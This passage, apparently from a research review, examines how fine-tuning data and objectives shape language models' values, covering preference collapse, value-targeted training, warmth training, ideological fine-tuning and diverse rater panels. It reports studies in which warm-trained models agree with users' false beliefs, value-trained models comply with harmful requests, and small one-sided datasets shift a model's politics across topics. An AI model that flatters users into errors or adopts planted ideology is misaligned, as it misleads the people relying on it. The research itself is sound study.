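Option numbers may again explain some of this. On WinoGrande, where the options are numbered 1 and 2, two teachers in a pair differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". A student could carry that habit over to the survey. This can't be the whole explanation, because a lean also passed from teacher to student through MMLU, which uses letters, and through GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out their solutions. The experiment doesn't identify how this happened. Someone who checked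 5,000 maths solutions for expressed values would find none, even though training on them can shift a model's answers to political questions.

### Ways to keep minority opinions

Several groups have tried to prevent the collapse by changing the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. In theory, the model then gives each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. But the pure version made OPT 1.3B produce unnatural text, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus rewards any kind of variety. A modified version, which applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, brought the models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did.

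Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two, so that one setting, $\alpha$, controls variety and another controls closeness to the reference model. The exponent on the raters' preferences becomes $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\beta$, and at $\alpha = 1$ an 80% majority counts as 80%. The researchers got the best results with settings between $\alpha = 1$ and standard training, because quality dropped when $\alpha$ was too large. They suggest that this is partly because disagreement among raters is often error, in which case siding with the majority helps. The formula treats errors and differences of opinion the same way, so a developer has to decide which disagreements are which.

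In Yao and colleagues' method, the model first picks a belief, such as a degree of agreement with a statement, and then writes an answer that fits it. Training matches how often the model picks each belief to that belief's share in a group, and compares answers only with others based on the same belief, so training on one opinion no longer counteracts training on its opposite. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the target shares directly and use a language model to judge which perspective each answer expresses. In their tests, this raised the reward on one value dimension while moving the model's stances on another closer to the target.

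Changing the algorithm doesn't always prevent preference collapse. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that hold up in head-to-head comparisons, also has this problem, although it settles on a better answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews methods that replace the single set of preferences with a separate reward model for each group of raters, or even for each user. These methods need a way to determine whose preferences should apply in a given conversation.

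### From lopsided opinions to scarce values

All of these methods work with preferences already in the data. They could stop a 60% majority from becoming 98%, but they can't add a consideration that no answer mentions.

The main experiment has the same limit, because Liu and colleagues varied how one-sided the opinions were but kept their number fixed. In their party corpus for SFT, a group with a 10% share still has 250 examples, and the other 2,250 contradict them. A dataset with little about justice is different, because the rest of it is material such as recipes and code, which doesn't contradict any examples that support tenants' rights.

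The results apply best to data that contain both sides. For DPO, the empathy pairs that Arora and colleagues counted work like a mix slightly below 50%. The results would also apply well to a set of eviction answers that mostly defend landlords.

Two of the findings are relevant to scarcity. The first is from the dilution test, in which the number of opinion questions stayed at 2,500 while their share of the training data fell from all of it to a sixth. The models learned from them nearly as well at the lower share. Within that range, a topic's share of the data mattered much less than a reader of dataset audits might expect. It is uncertain whether this holds at the 2% or less that Obi and colleagues found for justice in HH-RLHF, where the examples are also far more varied than 100 questions reworded 25 times.

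The models' answers also shifted on questions for which they had no training examples, moving towards the opinions that their data favoured elsewhere. A model with few examples about tenants might likewise take its stance from the opinions its data favour on welfare or business regulation. The balance of opinion on related topics would then matter more when a topic has few examples of its own.

Both findings come from opinion questions, which don't test the quality of an answer. To measure how a scarcity of examples affects quality, researchers would have to keep the balance of opinions fixed, vary the number of examples from perhaps 25 to 2,500, and have people grade the models' advice.

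## What else changes when one value is trained in

A developer who reads the audits may want to add a value such as justice or empathy rather than rebalance opinions. Arora and colleagues tried this with the 15 values they had counted in four preference datasets. For each value, they took the pairs in which only one answer expresses it and, if raters had rejected that answer, swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value. In the original data, raters had chosen the empathetic answer about as often as they had rejected it. After the swap, all 66,509 empathy pairs favoured empathy.

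They ran DPO with each of the 15 sets on eight open-weight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. Three were base models and five had already been through some post-training. Each trained model then answered 6,360 of IssueBench's writing requests on political issues. The language model that had labelled the training pairs also listed the values in these answers.

### Training and instructions compared

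The researchers also tried using a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request, to tell the models to express the value. The table gives the percentage of answers that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
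| Mistral Nemo, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1, after SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2, after SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1, full post-training | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, full post-training | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, full post-training | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

Training alone hardly changed the five models that had already been through post-training, raising the average share of answers that expressed the target value from 2.8% to 4.2%. An instruction alone raised it to 34%, and the instruction and training together raised it to 39%. Base models responded to training but not to the instruction alone, probably because they had not yet learned to follow instructions.

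This seems at odds with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO can reverse a model's stance on abortion, but the two studies used different data and training settings. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs took opposite sides on the same issues as their test questions. Arora and colleagues' pairs came from general-purpose datasets, so the two answers in a pair could differ in many ways besides the value. They also used half the learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights. So DPO can change a finished assistant, but ordinary pairs that happen to express a value may not be enough.

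Instructions reduced the number of different values that appeared in a model's answers, whereas training alone kept that number about the same or raised it slightly in post-trained models.

### Why more pairs didn't mean more of the value

The next table gives the average percentage of answers, across all eight models, that expressed the target value when the researchers combined training with an instruction. A larger $\beta$ in DPO keeps a model closer to its starting point.

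| Value | Training pairs | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 59.0 | 24.6 | 16.0 |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51.4 | 21.9 | 9.5 |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 25.4 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 82.4 | 46.9 | 39.4 |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Justice | 3,590 | 58.9 | 50.4 | 49.9 |

Curiosity had more than four times as many pairs as justice, but at the usual setting of 0.1, justice appeared in half of the answers and curiosity in 14%. The number of pairs didn't determine how often a value appeared.

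The test requests were about political issues, where justice is often relevant, so the results don't show that 3,590 pairs are enough to teach justice. Curiosity mostly shows up in conversation as follow-up questions, which a poem about capitalism has little room for. A test with personal conversations might have favoured curiosity instead.

The paper doesn't report how often individual values appeared before training, but justice was probably common already. Even when the researchers trained and instructed post-trained models to express deception or violence, justice was among the five most frequent values in the models' answers.

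With neither training nor an instruction, the eight models expressed a given value in 2.4% of answers on average, so the percentages for all 15 values add up to about 36. Justice therefore can't have appeared in more than about 36% of answers, which would mean that training and the instruction together raised it by at least about 14 points. This limit is uncertain because the paper's averages are inconsistent. The combined setting averages 34% when calculated from the results for each model but 21% when calculated from the results for each value at $\beta = 0.1$, and these should be the same number.

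Justice's share stayed at 50% as $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, while the shares of honesty and creativity dropped. If the pairs had taught the models to express justice, its share should have dropped too. Most of that 50% therefore probably came from the instruction and the political subject matter. The pairs seemed to add much only at the lowest $\beta$, perhaps nine points.

This is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about how little justice appears in fine-tuning data, because the models could already write about justice when it was relevant to a request or when they were told to. But the measure only records whether an answer expresses justice, so an essay that mentions it in passing counts as much as one that reasons about it well.

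### Related values rise together

Training and instructing a model to express one value also brought out others. Models meant to express justice often also expressed fairness and equality, those meant to express creativity also expressed innovation, and those meant to express honesty also expressed transparency and respect. Part of this overlap comes from vocabulary, because a language model that lists every value in an answer will often write both "justice" and "fairness" for the same sentence.

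In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used a measure that depends less on such labels. They had models judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's values. They calculated how closely the changes in different values correlated across scenarios. Conformity, tradition and security often changed along with other values, and the overall pattern resembled how Schwartz's values relate in people.

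In Chen and Shen's training results, values moved together almost as much when training failed to change its target as when it succeeded. When they trained Qwen3 4B to value power less, DPO mostly improved the target score by 0.10 to 0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1, while SFT never improved it by more than 0.03. Yet their measure of linkage was 0.12 to 0.16 for DPO and 0.10 to 0.13 for SFT. Chen and Shen call this linkage a tax on alignment, but these results don't show that it is a side effect of progress toward the target.

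### Effects on refusals and human-like language

Arora and colleagues also gave the models about 500 harmful instructions. Models trained and instructed to express empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more of these than the original models did. Those meant to express violence or deception refused fewer, and those meant to express creativity refused the fewest.

The creativity result may come from how the researchers built the training sets. A refusal is rarely creative, so in a pair with a refusal and a harmful but inventive answer, the inventive answer would carry the creativity label. The label swap would then reward that answer even if raters had rejected it as harmful. Legality and honesty probably appear more often in refusals, so the same procedure would encourage refusing. If this is right, a developer could avoid much of the problem by removing harmful requests from the creativity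 pairs.

Training models on any of the 15 values made them sound more human in some respects. On a test of 14 human-like behaviours, every set of models showed more empathy and more validation (affirming the user's feelings and opinions). Models meant to express humour sometimes claimed to have a physical body. Every set of models expressed desire less often.

Arora and colleagues conclude that training in any value makes models more validating and sycophantic. This test didn't directly measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. An assistant can tell someone that their anger is understandable without accepting their account of the facts. The side effect appears with values as different as justice and violence, so it may also have a cause unrelated to the particular value. All the trained models had seen more chat data and received an instruction, while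 the comparison models had done neither. Training another model on randomly chosen pairs, with an instruction to express no particular value, would show how much of the effect the values themselves cause.

### What warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested for sycophancy directly. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users donated. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then used SFT to train five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters judged the trained models' answers to be warmer than those of the original models.

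The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four sets of questions with verifiable answers: 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. These are large increases, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The difference depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
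|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, so that range probably refers to the harder conditions.

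Several checks support the idea that warmth caused the errors. The warm models gave slightly shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a maths test, also stayed about the same, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. The figure was around 90% in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which included this check for only two models.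 Adding GPT-4o made the result slightly less uniform but didn't change its direction.

A cold style isn't neutral. Learning to give short, direct answers might itself improve accuracy, which could hide damage from training on ShareGPT. In that case, part of the accuracy difference between warm and cold models would come from the benefit of cold training. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

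*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) gives some support to this possibility. Based on controls that used the same data, it attributes much of the damage from SFT on ShareGPT to distribution shift (training a model on text unlike what it has learned to write) rather than to the warm rewriting. But it also found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy made models more empathetic and weakened their factual recall. Warmth probably does reduce accuracy somewhat, then, but the 7.4 points may overstate the effect.

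Arora and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU and GSM8K after training in any of their 15 values, and contrast this with the warmth results. They suggest that scores held up because they used existing preference data rather than synthetic rewrites. The two results differ less than they imply, since four of the five warm models also kept their MMLU scores. Training alone also hardly changed how often Arora and colleagues' post-trained models expressed the target values, so there may have been little for the benchmarks to detect. Neither benchmark includes users who are sad or mistaken, and the warm models' errors increased most with those users.

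### Training on Schwartz's values

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained models on whole profiles of values instead of single values. They made 154 versions of Llama 2 7B, each with its own ranking of Schwartz's ten values. 140 of the profiles came from European Social Survey respondents, and 14 were artificial extremes, such as caring only about power. Each model first learned to write arguments that fit its profile and then to predict how strongly someone with that profile would agree with statements about values.

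The researchers then had the models complete 3,000 sentences chosen to provoke toxic language, ten times each. The table gives the share of sentences for which at least one completion was toxic.

| Training | Share with a toxic completion |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 4.9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 5.9% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% |
| Value profiles, average of 154 models | 30.9% |

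Toxic training data can't explain the increase. A standard classifier rated only five of the more than 8,000 texts as possibly toxic and none as clearly toxic. An audit for harmful examples would have passed this dataset.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the models behave as people with those values would, for better or worse. The argumentative style of the data could instead have caused the increase, because every text takes a side on a controversial issue. The comparison datasets contain instructions, corrected sentences and summaries, none of which are argumentative. Training a model on the same arguments without selecting them by value would separate these explanations.

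Universalism, Schwartz's term for tolerance and for protecting all people and nature, is the closest of his ten values to justice, so its results are relevant to anyone who wants more justice in training data. Models that ranked universalism higher were more likely to comply with requests for deception and improper political campaigning. When asked to glorify violence against protesters at the US Capitol, one such model wrote that violence is sometimes necessary for justice and freedom.

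The models trained in universalism were worse for deception and political campaigning than models trained in other values, but slightly safer than the original model. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, they scored 3.43 for deception, compared with 3.51 for the original, and 3.50 for political campaigning, compared with 3.94. With 250 combinations of values and harm categories, about a dozen would also look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

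Some of the other correlations seem to come from the topics of the training texts. Surprisingly, models that valued power were less likely to help with violence or deception. The researchers found that the arguments labelled with power often called for preventing violence. Similarly, the data for stimulation, a value that covers excitement and novelty, included a debate on police entrapment that was strict towards offenders, and models trained on this data were less willing to help with illegal activity. A developer who adds texts because they express a value also adds any other opinions they contain.

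### Whether to add more empathy

These experiments don't support simply adding more empathetic answers to the training data. For an assistant that has already been through post-training, an instruction may bring out more empathy than thousands of preference pairs would, and it is easier to withdraw if something goes wrong. But instructions can also reduce accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues told models to be warm instead of training them, the drops in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than after training, but still reached 14 points for Qwen 2.5 32B when users stated a false belief.

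The accuracy problem was worst for the people who most needed empathy. Suppose the tenant with the mouldy flat writes that they can't stop crying and plan to stop paying rent because they think the law allows it. If the law where they live doesn't allow it, an assistant that sympathises and agrees could lead them to lose their home. A curt correction would serve them better, though ideally the assistant would correct the mistake kindly.

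Training data can show a model how to be both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they haven't shown that either would work. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* compared training a model to be warm throughout with training it to adapt its tone to the task. Adapting the tone was better for honesty and avoiding sycophancy, while constant warmth improved empathy more consistently.

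More empathy also wouldn't make up for a scarcity of justice in the fine-tuning data. When Arora and colleagues trained and instructed models to express empathy, the five values that most often came with it were understanding, inclusivity, respect, support and compassion. Justice and fairness were not among them. A tenant facing eviction could get a kinder answer that still doesn't address whether the eviction is fair.

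## Adding under-represented values with small datasets and more varied raters

Arora and colleagues searched existing data for the values they wanted, but a developer can also write new examples that express those values. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried this at OpenAI with GPT-3, a 2020 base model, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They used 80 short texts, totaling about 120 kilobytes according to OpenAI's *improving language model behavior*.

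### Eighty answers for GPT-3

The researchers chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On injustice, it should oppose inequality and harmful stereotypes. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. They based the positions on US law and international human rights law.

The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad topics such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects the model had initially handled badly. A professional writer answered all 80 in an encyclopedic style, following the researchers' outlines for those ten. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the resulting model was worse.

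As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned another copy of each model on 100 passages from books and encyclopedia articles that were similar in length but took no particular stance. They tested every model on five new questions per subject and generated three answers to each. Three people rated how well each answer fitted the position, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average ratings for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

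| Subject | Original model | After the 80 texts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

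Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training texts, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Its accuracy on most tests of general ability stayed within 1% of the original model's.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the values in the texts. The original GPT-3 was a base model, so when asked how to treat cancer, it produced a rambling passage about sugar, meat and badly trained oncologists. The 80 texts taught the model to give a measured answer. The control passages didn't, because they weren't answers to questions. The gain was largest on human characteristics, where the intended position was that beauty and likeability are subjective, which an encyclopedic style already encourages. It was smallest on terrorism, where the model had to condemn something. Solaiman and Dennison suggest comparing their model with one trained on texts with the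 opposite values, which would separate the effect of the values from that of the style.

The answers about injustice also remained incomplete. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the original model began its answer with a joke. The fine-tuned model's answer explained the link between slavery, inherited poverty and prison, but left out racism in the criminal justice system.

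Ratings improved more in larger models, across eight sizes of GPT-3 from 125 million parameters upwards. Solaiman and Dennison expect still larger models to need fewer examples. They chose the number of texts by measuring punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question, not values. In trial runs, these measures levelled off at about 60 examples, so the researchers started with 70 and added the ten targeted ones later. Eighty texts were enough for a visible change, but 20 might have worked as well, and 800 might have worked much better.

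### One-sided answers on a single topic

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) experimented with opposing political opinions. They had GPT-4 generate about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers with the same leaning on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five.

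GPT-4 classified the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after training on gender and sexuality only.

| Topic of the test questions | Before training | After left-leaning answers | After right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.96 | +0.34 |
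| Race | −0.83 | −0.95 | +0.33 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.68 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.22 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.53 | +0.09 |

The lean spread to every other topic. GPT-3.5 moved further to the right on most topics. For example, its score on immigration went from −0.29 to +0.80 after fine-tuning on the same right-leaning answers about gender.

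On gender itself, Llama's score ended up almost the same as that of its training data. GPT-4 classified only 43% of the right-leaning answers on gender as right-leaning, 49% as neutral and 8% as left-leaning, which gives the data a score of +0.35. SFT should produce this match, although the test seems to have included questions from the training set.

Smaller amounts of data also had an effect. With 100 right-leaning answers about gender, Llama moved well to the right on the economy and race but barely moved on immigration. With 100 left-leaning answers, its immigration score fell to about −0.7. In another run, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 one-sided answers into all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and the model still shifted substantially. The one-sided answers made up about 2% of that mixture, close to the share that Obi and colleagues found for justice in HH-RLHF using a classifier. A share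 that small can therefore have a large effect if all the answers in it lean the same way.

The measured shifts probably overstate what ordinary users would see, because the prompt that Chen and colleagues list for generating answers instructs the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology", which discourages balanced replies. On the Political Compass Test, with a Claude model as the judge, right-leaning training moved Llama by only 0.03 to 0.34, depending on the training topic, and GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89. So the finding that the shifts spread to new questions is well supported for GPT-3.5, but less so for Llama when the training leans right.

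### Mild examples can spread too

Chen and colleagues' training answers were openly about politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an assistant that had already been post-trained, on much milder material. Each dataset had 50 to 200 question-and-answer examples that were mostly factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. One set contained answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose that favoured free markets. Matching sets contained left-leaning or balanced answers to the same questions.

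The right-leaning set moved answers on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, to the right, and the left-leaning set moved them to the left. Mixing in generic data didn't remove the effect. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them shifted answers in the same direction, but less far.

Graham and colleagues also scored answers to leading questions from 0 to 1 for extremity. After right-leaning economics training, the model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left views. Much of the increase therefore looks like a greater tendency to go along with leading questions. The opposite shifts on ordinary topics are better evidence that the model picked up an ideology.

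One of the datasets resembles what a developer might write to add justice as a value. It has 50 answers to workplace questions about hiring, reviews and conflicts. The answers explain individual complaints in terms of wider structures and focus on the affected employee's perspective. Graham and colleagues found that training on workplace policy also shifted answers on unrelated topics. Fifty similar answers about housing, written from the tenant's perspective, might also change what a model says about policing or taxes, and a developer who tested only housing questions would miss that change.

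By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that thousands of preference pairs barely changed finished assistants. The results most likely differ because Graham and colleagues' examples all expressed the same outlook and SFT pushed the model towards all of them, whereas Arora and colleagues' pairs were far more mixed.

Evidence on instructions is also mixed. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning considerably improved the match with each position, and explicit prompts added little, whereas in Arora and colleagues' experiments the instruction produced most of the effect. Paschalides and colleagues' training tasks, such as completing party manifestos, dealt directly with ideology, which may have left less for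 a prompt to add.

### More varied raters, and answers worth choosing between

Developers can also leave the choice of values to raters and recruit a wider range of them. HH-RLHF's comparisons came from only 115 people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) draws on 1,500 people, including samples that match the British and US populations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on these data, participants from 75 countries first filled in a survey about themselves and the behaviour they wanted from an AI. They then wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to the participant's profile, so researchers can see which kinds of people prefer which answers.

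Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it gets. In the paper that introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how much this restricts the choice. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional values (such as religion and respect for authority) versus secular-rational values, and survival values (such as economic and physical security) versus self-expression. For each everyday request, participants chose among a balanced answer, two answers from opposite ends of one dimension, and a typical answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

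People in every country differed widely, but 21 language models answering in English almost always expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. Their answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. That figure excludes cases where people chose the typical Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Many people therefore liked a standard model answer, whether for its values or its style.

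Developers usually draw candidate answers independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, about 15% of sets of four independent answers will include one, which is the average that Zhang and colleagues found. They instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the proportion of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the proportion with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

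To test whether this helps training, the researchers took about 5,500 opening messages from PRISM and made three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a target value. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged Llama 3.1 8B to express that value better after SFT and DPO than before. A score of 0.50 means no change.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, diverse answers |
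|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Secular-rational | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Survival | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Self-expression | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Asking one model for diverse answers worked better than collecting answers from 21 models. GPT-4o chose and evaluated answers the same way for all three sets, so its mistakes as a judge can't easily explain the difference.

Sharper contrasts explain only part of the improvement. SFT uses only the chosen answers, yet diverse candidates also raised its result for traditional values from 0.50 to 0.70. With more variety to choose from, the chosen answers expressed the target value more often or more clearly. DPO then raised the result to 0.81.

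The researchers used this kind of sampling to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion divides on a single request. But Zhang and colleagues' training experiment had no human raters, so it can't show how a model trained on this panel's choices would behave.

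### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the raters directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The 18% and 44% figures come from an ordinal regression, so they most likely describe the odds of a higher rating, not the rating itself.

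The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on the ratings of different groups. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison.

- Liberal raters' feedback led to emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservative raters' feedback did.
- White raters' feedback led to emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than Black raters' feedback did.
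- Women's feedback led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's feedback did.

These differences are larger than chance would explain, but they are only 3 to 5 percentage points, probably in part because people within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, far below the 0.85 that Obi and colleagues' trained annotators reached.

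The results don't establish that some groups give better feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so a higher score for emotional awareness means a closer match to GPT-4o-mini's standard for it. Its ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but experts may not share the standards of all the groups. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on Black raters' feedback, and asking them would better test whether that model had learned their preferences.

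How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with the untrained model, training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, training on the majority verdict lowered it by 0.158, and training only on answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information.

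The amount of data can't explain most of the gap between majority voting and the other methods, unless majority voting also discarded answers on which no rating had a majority. Keeping all the ratings, about three per answer, gave the model about three times as many examples as keeping one. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all, at 0.229. Lower toxicity is not the same as representing minority views, which this experiment didn't measure.

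### What each remedy can change

The evidence of changed behaviour is strongest for adding new examples, because they work without raters. However, the change spreads beyond the topic the developer intended. More varied answers and more varied raters both work through preference pairs, and each depends on the other.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers about evictions, but only 50 contrast an answer that mentions the tenant's rights with one that doesn't. If raters split evenly, their preferences in those 50 pairs cancel out. If a new panel prefers the answer that mentions rights 70% of the time, it chooses that answer in 35 pairs and the other in 15, a margin of 20. If the developer also generates more varied answers, so that 600 pairs have this contrast, the same panel produces a margin of 240. With the original raters, the preferences in those 600 pairs would still cancel out.

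Zhang and colleagues' experiment was a best case for contrasts, because GPT-4o aimed to choose the target value every time. Human raters would be less consistent, so the effect would probably be smaller. Ali and colleagues had people rate answers from a single model, and their panel might have made more difference if the answers had been more varied. An experiment that varied both the answers and the raters would show how much each contributes.

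If a topic hardly appears in the data, neither change to the preference pairs would be enough. The developer would first need more prompts about it. A wider panel can also help supply these, as in Community Alignment, which includes prompts that participants wrote about things important to them.

### Who decides what to add

The main objection to adding new examples is that someone has to choose the values in them. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that Solaiman and Dennison's process depends on the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators. In the pair's experiment, 74% of the evaluators were White and none was over 54. Solaiman and Dennison accept much of this objection, saying that no single entity should determine how models behave everywhere and that their own positions reflect a US point of view.

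They also argue that having no position "is still a position". Existing data already favour some values, as WildChat's many neutral answers did, and leaving the data unchanged keeps that balance. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a developer can avoid choosing, but it doesn't give the developer's choice any special authority.

Ali and colleagues would give the public more say, with experts supporting that process instead of replacing it. But whoever organises a panel still decides which groups to balance and which questions to ask. Representative samples are also hard to recruit. In Community Alignment's full sample, 69% of the Indian participants were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call, and everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. The researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

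A representative panel could still vote for something unfair. If most people want a model to dismiss a minority's complaints, a panel that represents them accurately would reproduce that preference. Solaiman and Dennison's use of human rights law offers some protection against this, but it gives the public less control.

Another approach is to avoid training in a single balance of values. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that estimates the distribution of opinion in a population when the model answers, without training on opinion data. The method simulates several perspectives within each demographic group and combines them using demographic statistics. This could help someone who wants to know how the public divides on rent control, but it would be much less useful to a tenant deciding how to respond to an eviction notice.

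For questions like the tenant's, developers may not need to settle the political balance first. People who disagree about rent control could still agree that an answer should state the law correctly, mention the tenant's options and apply the same standards to the landlord. Examples written to those criteria would add the under-represented values with less risk of favoring one political side. Because the effects of mild examples spread so far in Graham and colleagues' experiments, developers should still check the trained model's answers on other political topics.

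## How much of a model's leaning comes from pretraining

All the experiments so far show that changing the fine-tuning data can move a model's stances, but an ordinary assistant's leaning could still come from pretraining. Pretraining text contains many arguments about rents, taxes and policing, and if most of them favour one side, the base model may lean that way too. Fine-tuning would then mainly teach the model to answer questions, which would make the existing leaning visible. In that case, balancing the fine-tuning data would leave the source of the leaning unchanged.

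### Political content at each stage

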